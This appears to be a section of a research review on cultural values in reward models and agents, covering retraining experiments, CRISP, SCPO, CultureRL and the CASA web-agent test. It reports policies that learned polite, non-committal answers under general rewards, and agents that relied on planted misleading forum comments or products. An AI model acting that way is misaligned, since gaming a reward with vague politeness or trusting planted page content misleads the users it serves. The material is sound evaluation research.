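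### Retraining with the same data

To find out how much preference data it takes to remove the split, the researchers trained their own reward models from instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and ran the token search on every copy.

As the two reward models trained on 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, their scores moved closer together. The Gemma-based model began to give higher scores to agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model to communion words such as "families". But the scores stopped converging about a third of the way through training, and a gap remained.

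The researchers then trained on subsets of a second dataset, from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. Changing the dataset had little effect, but adding data helped, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the gap between Llama and Gemma. That figure depends on the models. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap did not narrow during the Skywork run and may have widened, and it remained after about 100,000 pairs from the second dataset.

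The researchers also examined a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. The two models still differed strikingly, but that team had used a technique that deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and this may preserve its leanings too. The models in the original "love" and "freedom" example came from the same team and used the same technique, so that example may exaggerate how much of a base model's leanings persists after ordinary training.

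The retraining runs are also limited, because they used small models and the published curves follow a single prompt. The training method adjusts only a small set of added weights and keeps the original weights fixed, which might protect what the model learned earlier. Even so, the runs are the best evidence that a reward model's values depend partly on its base model, because only the base model changed between them.

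### Why this is not yet evidence about culture

Agency and communion don't correspond to particular cultures, since people everywhere value both freedom and family. We also can't tell from scores for single words how a reward model would treat a conflict between them. An agency-leaning reward might favour a post office robot that lets a struggling customer finish the form herself, while a communion-leaning one might favour a robot that steps in. Nobody has tested whether the word scores carry over to choices like this. The 2025 paper found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers, but only to the same kind of question.

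Llama and Gemma both come from American companies, yet Gemma leans toward communion, as Qwen does. It is therefore hard to attribute Qwen's preference to its Chinese origin, especially since one model is not enough to represent a country.

The design also has a more basic limit, which is that it can only detect values on which two base models differ. If Llama and Gemma both learned the same Western assumptions from similar English text, the comparison would show no gap. Ghate and colleagues found a shared lean of this kind, toward secular values, in all six of their models. Christian and colleagues did not measure such a lean, though their results make it more plausible that it could come from pretraining.

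The prompts were also all in English, which may have hidden a larger source of variation. *Clash of Languages* (Wang, 2026) had 11 models from five countries write passages on political topics in 16 languages. The prompt language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in what counted as neutral as the choice of model did. The study examined passages rather than rewards, but it suggests that a token search in Hindi or Arabic might find bigger differences than a search across base models in English.

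### Why models keep choosing Japan

Another experiment does involve countries, though it measures language models rather than rewards. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 questions about subjects such as food, manners and politics, without specifying a place, and put them to eight models in 24 languages. One question asked what values shape family life "in region/place", and the prompt told the model to choose the place itself. Another model then extracted the countries from the answers.

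The models most often chose a country where the prompt's language is official. When those answers are excluded, Japan came first for five models and the United States for two, and the two countries tied for one. When prompted in English, the eight models together named Japan 2,893 times and the United States 2,028 times.

The preference for Japan is weak evidence about whose norms a reward would apply, because choosing an example of a culture is a different task from judging behaviour. A model may choose a culture that English-language writers often describe as distinctive, and still judge a stranger's behaviour by American standards. The preference therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with Eriksson and colleagues' finding that models' default judgments of manners match the norms they attribute to the United States or Australia.

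To find the stage responsible, the researchers compared eight pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions, in English only. The average counts were:

| | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with no usable answer | 243 | 13 |
| Mentions of Japan | 148 | 341 |
| Mentions of the United States | 299 | 343 |
| Mentions of India | 146 | 92 |
| Japan, per answered question | 0.14 | 0.26 |
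| United States, per answered question | 0.28 | 0.26 |

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning increased the focus on both Japan and the United States. The evidence for Japan is strong, since its count rose in all eight pairs. The American count rose in four pairs and fell in four. Its average increase also disappears once we account for pretrained models leaving far more questions unanswered, as the last row shows.

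They also say that tuning pushes models towards the same few countries wherever the developer is based, but their own counts partly contradict this. After tuning, mentions of China rose roughly three- to tenfold in the three Qwen models and fell in the other five models. That looks like an effect of Alibaba's tuning data. But tuning doesn't always increase mentions of the developer's country, since mentions of France fell in the model from Mistral, a French company.

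The researchers used OLMo for a finer comparison, because it is a family of open models whose developers also release the versions between training stages. The largest shift came with supervised fine-tuning. In one model, mentions of Japan rose from 35 to 395 at that stage and then to 478 after the remaining training. In another, mentions of the United States rose from 97 to 520 and then to 566.

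Pretraining still plays a part. The models named a wider range of countries in languages that make up more of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages (rank correlation .84). In Hausa or Amharic, they mostly named a country where people speak the language, or gave no usable answer.

### When preference data contain no disagreement about values

A study of political stances supports the focus on fine-tuning. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on two common sets of example answers and tracked their responses to 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. Training on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, raised a small Llama model's probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic set, raised that probability by only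 one point but raised the probability of supporting immigration by 15.

Preference training afterwards usually changed the model's stances less, although one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. The researchers suggest this is because the chosen and rejected responses in a standard preference dataset tend to express nearly the same values. When they built a dataset in which the two expressed different values, preference training could reshape the model's stances.

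This may also explain why a reward model keeps some of its base model's values. As a simplification, suppose its score for a response $y$ is

$$r(y)=a\,q(y)+b\,v(y)$$

where $q$ is how clear and accurate the response is, $v$ is how much it favours independence over family ties, and $b$ is a leaning from the base model. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the gap between the winner $w$ and the loser $l$:

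$$r(w)-r(l)=a\,[q(w)-q(l)]+b\,[v(w)-v(l)]$$

If both responses favour independence equally, the second term is zero whatever $b$ is. Training on that pair then provides no signal for changing $b$, even if every rater would have preferred family ties. In a real network $a$ and $b$ aren't separate numbers, so learning about quality can also change how much the model favours independence, but nothing in the comparison would move it toward the raters' preference.

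On this account, recruiting raters from more countries would help only if those raters also saw responses that differ in the relevant values. Bhatia and colleagues studied language models rather than reward models and did not examine pretraining, so applying this account to rewards is an inference.

### An earlier finding about American opinions

Researchers suspected that tuning was a source of these values before these experiments. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families at different stages of training, using survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Llama 2's answers matched Americans' 0.3 percentage points more often than Jordanians' before tuning and 4.5 points more often afterwards. They matched Americans' 2.5 points less often than Nigerians' before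 tuning and 3.5 points more often afterwards. The differences between Americans and respondents in Germany and Australia did not change significantly.

These shifts are small, and the models are now very old. Meta also never released the version of Llama 2 between fine-tuning and preference training, so the effects of the two stages can't be separated for that model. Researchers could separate them for other models in a test of how well models understand English dialects, which measures skill rather than values. In that test, fine-tuning produced most of the gap between American speakers and Indian or Nigerian ones.

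Their most relevant result for agents concerns Starling, a reward model trained on preferences that GPT-4 supplied. The researchers collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had Starling score answers naming each of 181 countries. Its overall ranking correlated at .93 with how favourably Americans rated countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, and at .85 with a 2023 poll. The researchers did not compare the ranking with polls from elsewhere, and people in many countries might also put Canada near the top and North Korea at the bottom. Starling's favourite country overall was Morocco, which a simple American bias would not predict.

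The language model trained on Starling's scores still ranked countries much as its base model had, instead of adopting this ranking. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions like these rarely came up in training, so the reward could not influence the answers.

### The stage each study implicates

The studies point to different stages partly because they measured different things:

| | What the researchers measured | Stage implicated |
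|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues, 2025 | Reward scores for every token | The base model, and probably preference data for the low scores of minority groups |
| Christian and colleagues, 2026 | Reward scores and word probabilities for agency and communion | Pretraining, which preference data partly offset |
| Fernandez de Landa and colleagues | Countries that language models choose as examples | Supervised fine-tuning |
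| Bhatia and colleagues | Language models' stances on political questions | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Ryan and colleagues | Language models' agreement with national opinion | Tuning as a whole |

Only the two papers by Christian and colleagues trace where a reward model's values come from, and only the 2026 paper includes a controlled experiment. Its results are good evidence that some of these values come from pretraining. Nobody has yet run the same experiment with values that are known to differ between societies.

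Raters are the least tested of the three possible sources of a reward model's values. Christian and colleagues swapped one preference dataset for another, but they did not choose the datasets for cultural differences between the raters. A direct test would collect judgments of the same responses from raters in two societies, then train a separate reward model on each set of judgments, starting from the same base model.

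## Training experiments with general and culture-specific rewards

A policy does not always learn the skew in its reward. For example, the language model trained on Starling's scores did not adopt Starling's ranking of countries. Researchers therefore have to train a policy to find out what it learns from a reward. In most experiments so far, the policy is a language model that writes a single answer to a question, so the results concern language models more than agents that act over time.

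### Seventeen reward models and one starting policy

Zhang and colleagues, who built the CARB benchmark, trained 17 copies of an 8-billion-parameter language model, each with a different reward model. They used 15,000 prompts, split equally among Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. They then tested the resulting models on three sets of questions about particular cultures, scoring one set by accuracy and having GPT-4o grade the other two.

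The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. If answer $i$ earns reward $R_i$, the strength of the push towards it is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover only the answers to that prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation matters a lot for slight biases. Suppose a model writes eight answers about the old man in the post office queue, and a reward model gives 0.51 to the four that keep the order of the queue and 0.50 to the four that serve him first. The pushes come out at +0.94 and −0.94. They would be exactly the same if the rewards had been 1 and 0. When nothing else separates the answers, GRPO treats a tiny lean as a strong preference, and only the penalty for leaving the base policy holds it back.

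A reward model's CARB score explained more than 60% of the variation in how well the trained policies did on the cultural questions. Its score on M-REWARDBENCH, the translated test of general ability, explained less than 10%, which was not statistically significant. So a general score, even from a multilingual test, is probably a poor guide for choosing a reward model when the policy needs to do well on cultural questions.

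The prediction is less reliable for any particular model. Zhang and colleagues also had 20 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from four language models. The rank correlation between CARB scores and the quality of the chosen answers ranged from .34 to .83, depending on the language model and the task. The three sets of test questions also lean towards testing knowledge, and a policy can state the facts about a custom without acting on them.

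### How CRISP turns a norm into a scene

In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested conduct more directly. They trained a reward model for culturally appropriate behaviour, used it to train three policies, and compared the results with those from a general reward model.

The 1,629 starting norms came from three existing collections, and each was a short statement about one culture. For each norm, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 generated up to three settings that differed in time, place and the relationship between the people. For each setting, it then wrote a scene and a question about what the main character should do. The scene had to make the norm relevant without stating it.

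More copies of GPT-5.5 checked each scene. One answered the question without being shown the norm. A second was shown the norm and judged whether the answer was appropriate and whether the scene revealed the norm. If the first copy failed to infer the norm, a third planned changes to the scene and a fourth rewrote it. Scenes that still failed after five rounds were dropped.

This left 4,430 scenes covering 19 cultures. South Africa is the only one from sub-Saharan Africa. The checking could have favoured customs GPT-5.5 already had information about, but only ten norms lost all their scenes. It more likely affected the scenes themselves, because the models rewrote them until GPT-5.5 could read them correctly. Yuan and colleagues set aside 222 scenes as a test called NormCompass.

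To get preference data, Yuan and colleagues collected answers from ten language models and added others written to be better or worse. They gave the norm to a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and had it grade each answer from 1 (a clearly wrong action) to 5 (a fully appropriate one). Answers too generic to judge either way got a 3. In each pair of answers to the same scene, the one with the higher grade counted as preferred. They then used the Bradley–Terry formula to fit two small reward models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. These models are given the name of the culture but not the norm, so they must infer it.

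### Choosing worse than chance

Yuan and colleagues first used the reward models for best-of-N sampling. Besides NormCompass, they used the open-ended questions from *CultureForest* (2026), a benchmark that bases each question on three norms from an expert-checked guide to national customs. A small model trained for the purpose estimates the probability that an answer satisfies each norm, violates it or is neutral, meaning that it does neither. If strict and flexible norms get similar answers, the score is roughly

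$$100\times\left(s-\tfrac{1}{2}n-v\right)$$

where $s$, $n$ and $v$ are the shares of satisfied, neutral and violated norms. The scale runs from −100 to 100, and an answer that commits to nothing scores −50.

| Reward model choosing among 16 answers | NormCompass (1 to 5) | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 3.60 | 56.93 |
| CRISP, 4B | 3.92 | 60.23 |
| CRISP, 0.6B | 3.87 | 58.89 |
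| QRM Gemma-2, 27B | 3.80 | 56.23 |
| Skywork Gemma-2, 27B | 3.79 | 56.01 |
| Skywork V2 Llama-3.1, 8B | 3.69 | 55.63 |
| INF-ORM Llama-3.1, 70B | 3.83 | 55.44 |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3, 4B | 3.71 | 55.37 |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3, 0.6B | 3.60 | 54.49 |
| ArmoRM Llama-3, 8B | 3.75 | 54.45 |

On CultureForest, all seven general reward models chose worse than chance. A reward unrelated to cultural quality would have matched random choice, so these rewards must have slightly favoured worse answers. All seven also did worse when choosing from 16 answers than from 8, as one would expect from such a bias.

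The losses are small, between 0.7 and 2.5 points on a 200-point scale, and came from answers by models other than Qwen3-8B, such as Llama 3.1 8B. With eight answers from Qwen3-8B, all seven general reward models beat chance. On NormCompass, six of the seven beat chance and one matched it.

Two of the seven, Skywork Gemma-2 and INF-ORM, were among the ten best reward models on CARB, so a good CARB score doesn't guarantee good choices here. CARB's wrong answers are mostly about the wrong country, whereas the candidates here are all attempts to answer for the right one.

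### What three policies learned

Yuan and colleagues then trained three language models with GRPO on the CRISP scenes. Each run had 880 steps, with four scenes per step and eight answers per scene. The general reward came from Skywork V2 Qwen3, which has the same size and base model as the larger CRISP reward model, so size and base model can't explain the difference between these two reward models.

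Some runs added a second reward, called norm grounding supervision. A classifier is given the norm and estimates the probability that the policy's written reasoning draws on it, and training adds a fraction of that probability to the main reward.

The table also includes CulShield, a set of yes-or-no questions about cultural knowledge.

| Policy and reward | NormCompass | CultureForest | CultureForest, valid answers only | CulShield |
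|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B**, before training | 3.27 | 56.18 | 56.72 | 73.07 |
| Skywork | 3.52 | 23.96 | 24.29 | 76.66 |
| CRISP | 3.69 | 57.60 | 58.13 | 80.19 |
| CRISP with grounding | 3.86 | 60.28 | 61.46 | 77.91 |
| **Qwen3-8B**, before training | 3.71 | 60.07 | 60.69 | 69.59 |
| Skywork | 3.60 | 29.39 | 31.88 | 72.42 |
| CRISP | 3.95 | 60.08 | 60.87 | 74.09 |
| CRISP with grounding | 4.01 | 58.75 | 61.24 | 74.41 |
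| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B**, before training | 2.29 | 39.93 | 46.99 | 55.83 |
| Skywork | 2.77 | 31.92 | 33.07 | 61.77 |
| CRISP | 3.02 | 51.79 | 56.14 | 60.47 |
| CRISP with grounding | 3.09 | 53.72 | 57.14 | 57.24 |

Qwen3-4B improved on NormCompass when trained with the Skywork reward, but its CultureForest score fell by more than half. When trained with CRISP's reward, it improved on both. Qwen3-8B's CultureForest score fell by about as much with the Skywork reward, while the DeepSeek model's score started lower and fell less.

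Formatting errors explain almost none of these losses. Answers that broke the required format scored zero, so a policy could lose points without a change in its judgment. But with those answers removed, Qwen3-4B still fell from 56.72 to 24.29. The DeepSeek model made many formatting errors before training and far fewer afterwards, which hid part of its decline. Formatting errors explain only the slight CultureForest loss of Qwen3-8B under CRISP with grounding, which becomes a slight gain when only valid answers are counted.

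All three policies trained with the Skywork reward improved on CulShield, which tests cultural knowledge, and the DeepSeek model scored higher with Skywork than with either CRISP reward. This is a reason for caution about the CARB result, since a reward that helps on knowledge questions can still make open-ended answers worse.

The same Skywork reward model had done slightly better than chance when choosing among eight of Qwen3-8B's answers (60.5 against 59.6), but training Qwen3-8B on it halved the score. Best-of-N can only pick from answers the policy already gives, while training can move the policy to answers it would hardly ever have given, where the reward model may be much less reliable. Qwen3-4B's CultureForest scores fell progressively over the run, which fits this explanation.

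### Broken norms or vague answers?

Vaguer answers are more likely than norm violations to explain most of Qwen3-4B's fall from 56 to 24 on CultureForest, since either can lower the score. If the model violated almost no norms before or after training, the scoring formula implies that it satisfied about 71% of norms before and 49% after, with neutral answers making up the rest. If the answers that stopped satisfying norms had all violated them instead, the model would have ended up violating about 16% of norms. None of the models in *CultureForest*'s breakdown, including some very weak ones, violated more than 1.5%.

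The NormCompass result is also evidence against widespread norm violations, because inappropriate actions score 1 or 2 there and Qwen3-4B's average rose. But vagueness is an imperfect explanation, since generic answers score at most 3 and the average rose to 3.52.

Part of the fall may come from the measurement. The model that scores CultureForest answers has only 0.8 billion parameters, and heavy training could have produced a style of answer that it often marks as neutral. Yuan and colleagues provide weak evidence for this in a test of another reward, modelled on an earlier method called CuSiR, in which Llama 3 judges score culture, social conduct and politeness separately. Qwen3-4B scored 24.52 after training with this reward, almost the same as with Skywork. Such different rewards are unlikely to teach the same wrong customs, but both could encourage the same polite, non-committal prose.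 Having people from the countries concerned read a few hundred answers would probably settle the question.

The CuSiR result also shows that a culture-specific reward does not always help. The reward lowered all three policies' scores on all three tests, even though the culture judge was given the correct norm.

### The farewell gift

One of Yuan and colleagues' examples shows how a general reward can go wrong. At a farewell in a German workplace, co-workers give someone a present. The local custom is to open it on the spot. One answer recommends opening it in front of the group, and the other recommends thanking everyone warmly and opening it later in private. CRISP's reward model scored the first answer higher, while the general reward models favoured the second.

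The general reward models seem to have given higher scores to the answer that sounded more considerate, whatever the custom. This isn't a case of American norms being applied to Germans, since many Americans would also open the present in front of their colleagues.

Yuan and colleagues tested this more widely with 71 sets of three answers, written to be similar in fluency, tone and length. In each set, one answer followed the cultural norm, one was generic, and one politely violated the norm. General reward models could do well at ranking the appropriate answer above the generic one, but were considerably less reliable at ranking it above the polite violation. Norm violations could therefore have contributed to the CultureForest fall, since training on such a reward does little to discourage them when they are polite.

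It also suggests that a reward model can fail in one culture without carrying another culture's norms. If raters everywhere score polite answers higher, the model can learn politeness as a shortcut and reward it even where local custom calls for something else.

### GPT on both sides of the test

The main weakness of CRISP is that GPT-5.6 Sol graded both the training answers and the answers on NormCompass. If its judgments of appropriate behaviour are narrow, the reward model learns them, the policy learns them from the reward, and the NormCompass score rises as a result. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote and filtered the 71 sets of answers.

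Yuan and colleagues compared GPT's grades with people's. Two annotators graded 100 answers, and GPT agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.73 and 0.70). Because the annotators could also see the norm, the comparison shows that GPT applies a stated norm much as these people do, but not that most people in Iran or Argentina hold the norm or would want it applied in that scene.

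CultureForest is a better test because a different model does the scoring. CRISP's advantage there is very large over Skywork but much smaller over no training. On valid answers, CRISP's reward alone raised Qwen3-4B by 1.4 points, Qwen3-8B by 0.2 and the DeepSeek model by 9.2. The safest reading is that CRISP's reward mostly avoided harming the two Qwen3 policies and helped the DeepSeek model, the weakest policy, a lot.

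Most of this gain came from scenes where a policy had missed the norm before training. In scenes where the policy had already identified the norm clearly, its answers got worse under CRISP's reward, though the grounding reward reduced the decline.

All of these tests use single written answers. The policy recommends opening the present, but the tests don't require it to detect the awkward silence if that advice is wrong, or to choose what to do next.

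### Training the judge to reason about the culture

A designer can also try to improve the judge's reasoning. Think-as-Locals, Zhang and colleagues' method, trains a judge to write out criteria for what people in the culture would value before it compares two responses. The training is itself GRPO, with the judge as the policy. The judge earns +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, plus a bonus for useful criteria:

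$$\text{bonus}=\log P(\text{correct verdict}\mid\text{criteria})-\log P(\text{correct verdict})$$

If the judge gives the correct verdict a probability of 50% without the criteria and 80% with them, the bonus is $\log(0.8/0.5)$, or about 0.47. Criteria that sound culturally informed but make the correct verdict no more probable receive no bonus.

On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, the method raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge from 62.6% to 78.8%, and that of a 32-billion-parameter one from 71.4% to 84.3%. The larger trained judge beat Qwen3-235B, the best untrained judge, which scored 76.0% on these parts.

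Most of this gain probably comes from the training data. When Zhang and colleagues retrained an existing reasoning judge of the same size on their data, it reached 75.5%, so the written criteria and the bonus account for about 3 points of the smaller judge's 16-point gain. These figures measure how well the judges compare responses, and a policy trained on their verdicts might still find a weakness like the one in Skywork's reward.

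Sha and Zhu (2026), in *Verifying the Subjective*, apply a similar idea to languages with little training text. Their judges justify each point on a checklist that combines general reasoning steps with task-specific criteria. They trained policies with GRPO on the resulting rewards and report substantial improvements in response quality across 50 such languages, especially where ordinary reward models degrade most. A checklist makes the judge's standard visible, as an explicit rule does, but doesn't by itself make that standard reflect local norms.

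### Rewards fitted to one country's raters

Instead of relying on a model's idea of local preferences, researchers can ask local people. For PRISM, a 2024 preference dataset broader than most, people in many countries talked to language models, often about controversial subjects, and scored the replies. The dataset links the scores to a survey of the participants, so researchers can fit a reward to the scores from one country.

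*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) excluded the United States and Britain, which it treated as the majority view, and kept other countries with more than 20 participants. Only seven remained: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. All the conversations used were in English, so the Chilean and Mexican data come from people comfortable enough in English to discuss things with a chatbot.

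Their method, SCPO, starts from a general reward model and looks for the preferences on which a country differs. Suppose a Mexican participant preferred one reply to another, and the general reward model gives that preference a probability of $p$. In its basic form, SCPO discards the pair if $p$ is 0.5 or more, because the general model already agrees. It gives the remaining pairs the weight

$$W=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

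With $\beta=1$, the weight is 0.67 for a pair on which the general model mildly disagrees ($p=0.4$) and 0.11 for a pair on which it strongly disagrees ($p=0.1$).

Oh and colleagues reason that mild disagreements are more likely to reflect real cultural differences, while strong ones may be errors or extreme opinions. This is sensible for noisy data, but it assumes that real cultural differences are usually mild. If people in a country firmly prefer something that the general model firmly rejects, SCPO gives that preference almost no weight. It would handle small differences in tone well, but not differences like the Machiguenga's acceptance of low offers.

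The gains are modest. With a small reward model, accuracy averaged over the seven countries was 58.6% before any local training, 62.1% after ordinary training on each country's data, and 63.4% with a tuned version of SCPO. The largest improvement over ordinary training was in Mexico, at nearly 7 points. With a larger reward model, Tülu 3, ordinary training reached 62.9% and the best version of SCPO reached 63.0%. All of these reward models predict more than a third of local preferences incorrectly, compared with half for random guessing.

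SCPO raised the average match from 83.0 to 89.7 on a separate test that compares reward scores with national answers to opinion surveys. But Oh and colleagues report only the four countries where SCPO had done best on the PRISM data, which biases the average upward. Even among these four, Australia's match got slightly worse.

The weighting still helped. Training only on the disagreements, without the weights, lowered average accuracy to 46.9%, which is below chance. A reward model that learns only how Chileans differ from everyone else apparently loses what the two groups have in common, which is most of what it needs.

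More raters would reduce noise, but Bhatia and colleagues' work on preference data suggests that the responses matter too, because raters can't show that their values differ if both responses express the same values. Community Alignment, a 2025 dataset of preferences from people in five countries, uses responses that were deliberately generated to differ from each other. It is therefore a more promising basis for the missing experiment on raters, which would change only the society that supplies the judgments.

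### Majority survey answers as the reward

In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced preference data with the World Values Survey. They picked 62 questions whose most common answer differs between countries, grouped them into eight themes, and turned each country's most common answers into statements, such as one about adult children's duty to care for their parents. During training, a program finds the theme closest to the prompt, and GPT-4o-mini compares the policy's answer with the relevant country's statements. The reward is +1 if the answer supports at least one statement, −1 if it contradicts any, and 0 if it is unrelated or evasive.

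The experiment used 500 questions for each of nine countries to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. On a scale where 100 means that a model's survey answers are distributed exactly like the population's, the average match rose from 72.5 to 79.5 when each country had its own policy. Ordinary training on example answers reached 75.9. Iraq improved most, from 70.8 to 86.4, and the United States least, from 74.4 to 76.7. A single policy trained for all nine countries reached 82.8.

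The reward and this test both came from the survey, so much of the improvement is to be expected. In a more independent test, the policies had to detect offensive and hateful text in the countries' languages. The average score of the single-country policies on this second test rose from 41.2 to 48.3, which suggests that they learned something beyond the survey.

The reward is somewhat unreliable. Zhao and colleagues checked 101 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts by hand, all on Chinese norms, and agreed with 81% of them. This check doesn't show the model's accuracy on Iraqi or Bangladeshi norms, which may well be lower.

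More seriously, the method treats a country's most common answer as the correct one. If 55% of people in a country agree with a statement, an answer that agrees earns +1, a balanced answer earns 0, and an answer that disagrees earns −1. This repeats the pooling problem within a single country.

One of Zhao and colleagues' examples is the question of whether someone who has cut off their family entirely should still pay for a relative's care home or funeral. The policy trained for Iraq answers yes, because family is a fundamental responsibility. The policy trained on example answers gives considerations on both sides. Zhao and colleagues count the first answer as better aligned with Iraqi culture, and on average it may be. But the person most likely to ask is someone who has broken with their family, and they may have good reasons for not wanting the majority's view.

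### Learning from what people do

All of these methods depend on norms that a person or model has put into words or ratings. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts with what people did and looks for a reward that would make those actions likely.

The ultimatum game gives a simple example. Suppose that a Responder accepts an offer of $x$ with probability

$$P(\text{accept}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x-m)}}$$

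where $m$ is the offer that they are equally likely to accept or refuse, and $k$ is how consistently they choose. The method finds the values of $m$ and $k$ under which the recorded choices are most probable. Machiguenga Responders accepted nearly all of the low offers they received, so the estimate of $m$ would come out far below 30%. An agent trained on that reward would accept low offers as its neighbours do, and nobody would have had to explain the custom or define "fair".

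Behaviour reveals a norm only in situations that test it. Aché Proposers rarely offered less than 30%, so the records barely distinguish people who would accept any offer from people who would refuse less than 30%. An agent among the same people would also rarely see such low offers, so this limitation matters little unless the agent's arrival changes what people offer.

The method also needs a formula flexible enough to represent the local custom. A formula with a single threshold $m$ could not capture the Au and Gnau's refusal of very generous offers. And the method learns what people do, which may differ from what they approve of. Mapuche farmers accepted low offers that they considered unfair, so an agent that learned from them would accept such offers too, and nothing in its behavior would show the farmers' disapproval.

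Researchers at the University of Washington tried the approach with an online game in which players could make a sacrifice to help a partner. Agents that learned from a more generous cultural group became more generous, including in a new situation. The result is encouraging, partly because the policy controls an agent rather than writing answers. But helping in a game is one simple trait, and most manners would take far more observation to learn.

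### What the designer has to know about the user

Each method moves the problem of culture to a different place, and none of them removes it:

| Method | Needed for training | Needed when the policy is in use |
|---|---|---|
| CRISP | Written norms for each culture | The name of the culture in the prompt |
| Think-as-Locals | Correct verdicts on responses from several cultures | A prompt whose language or content reveals the culture |
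| Checklists | Criteria for each task | The user's language |
| SCPO | Preferences from people in each country | The user's country |
| CultureRL | National survey results | The user's country |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Records of local people in similar situations | Which group's behaviour applies |

Most of these methods require someone to label the user's culture. This is easy in an experiment, where every scene comes with the name of a culture. A post office robot in Toronto has no such label for the person at the counter, and guessing from an accent or a surname could offend that person more than any mistake about queues. Yuan and colleagues warn against using their reward models to make assumptions about individuals.

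Even a correct culture label may not be enough, because CRISP's reward model takes one culture per scene, and norms can belong to a place as well as to a person. Suppose the colleague leaving the German office is Japanese and would rather open the present at home. The model would presumably favour opening it in front of everyone if the label were "Germany", and might favour waiting if it were "Japan". The people in the room would probably ask her or let her decide.

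## Tests of agents acting in particular cultural settings

An agent that acts, rather than just giving advice, has to notice that a custom applies in the middle of another task and then change what it does. Researchers have tested this in online shops, in conversations and in simulated rooms and streets. Most of the agents were prompted general-purpose language models, so their behaviour reflects all of their training rather than any single reward.

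### A clock for a new baby

In China, people associate giving a clock with sending someone off to their end, so a clock makes a bad present. Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents*, built a test called CASA from customs like this one. They had GPT-4o write requests that breach a norm in one of 17 countries, and three people from each country checked the norms. One request asks the agent to find a loudly ticking clock for a friend in China who has just had a baby. (Parents elsewhere might not be grateful either.)

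CASA has 618 of these requests, about half for an online shop and half for a discussion forum. Awareness coverage is the share of these requests where the agent's response acknowledges the breached norm.

In another part of CASA, the problem is on the web page. The user asks only for a present for the friend in China, but every product on the page is a loudly ticking clock. On the forum, the page contains invented comments that contradict a norm, such as a claim that people in Thailand can treat monks casually. The violation rate is the share of cases in which the agent picks one of the products or relies on the comments. GPT-4o judged the responses in both parts.

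| Shop / forum, % | Awareness as a plain assistant | Awareness as a web agent | Awareness as an agent, rewritten prompt | Violation rate as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 / 57 | 8 / 8 | 26 / 51 | 46 / 57 |
| GPT-4 | 22 / 47 | 5 / 6 | 32 / 53 | 35 / 43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20 / 51 | 12 / 9 | 45 / 60 | 25 / 48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 / 41 | 9 / 5 | 13 / 31 | 36 / 15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17 / 53 | 3 / 1 | 10 / 27 | not reported |

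Qiu and colleagues summarise the agents' results as awareness below 10% and violation rates above 40%. Nine of the ten awareness figures are below 10%, but only four of the eight violation rates are above 40%.

The drop between the first two columns is the more interesting result, because the models and requests are the same in both. On the forum, GPT-4o pointed out the norm 57% of the time as a plain assistant and 8% of the time as an agent. The researchers suggest that agents concentrate on pulling search terms out of the request. The prompt probably contributed too, because it gave the agent two worked examples with no cultural content and told it to stop only if a task was impossible. The rewritten prompt used culturally sensitive examples and added that a task could be impossible because it broke a cultural norm. With this prompt, GPT-4 was more aware as an agent than as a plain assistant.

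That prompt specifies what the agent should look for, so the test no longer measures whether the agent notices a norm by itself. The prompt also reduced the share of acceptable shopping requests that GPT-4 handled well from 91% to 72%.

The violation rate is harder to interpret than awareness, because an agent that does nothing commits no violations. A version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on 10,000 cultural questions and answers had a violation rate of only 7% in the shop, but the researchers found that fine-tuned models often searched for a phrase from the request or gave up early. The agents were also poor in general, with GPT-4o completing fewer than 10% of ordinary tasks on the same kinds of site.

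### Newer models in simulated rooms and streets

All of those models are now very old, and newer tests of shopping agents have not repeated the experiment. *ShoppingComp* (2025) found that GPT-5.2 passed 35% of the benchmark's safety criteria, compared with 77% for human experts, but left multilingual tests to future work. *GTA* (2026) did compare languages, and found that an agent called Browser Use completed none of the tasks on a German site or an Italian one, and 6% to 8% of those on two American health sites. These success rates are too low to show much about norms, because an agent that can't operate a page doesn't get far enough to follow or break them.

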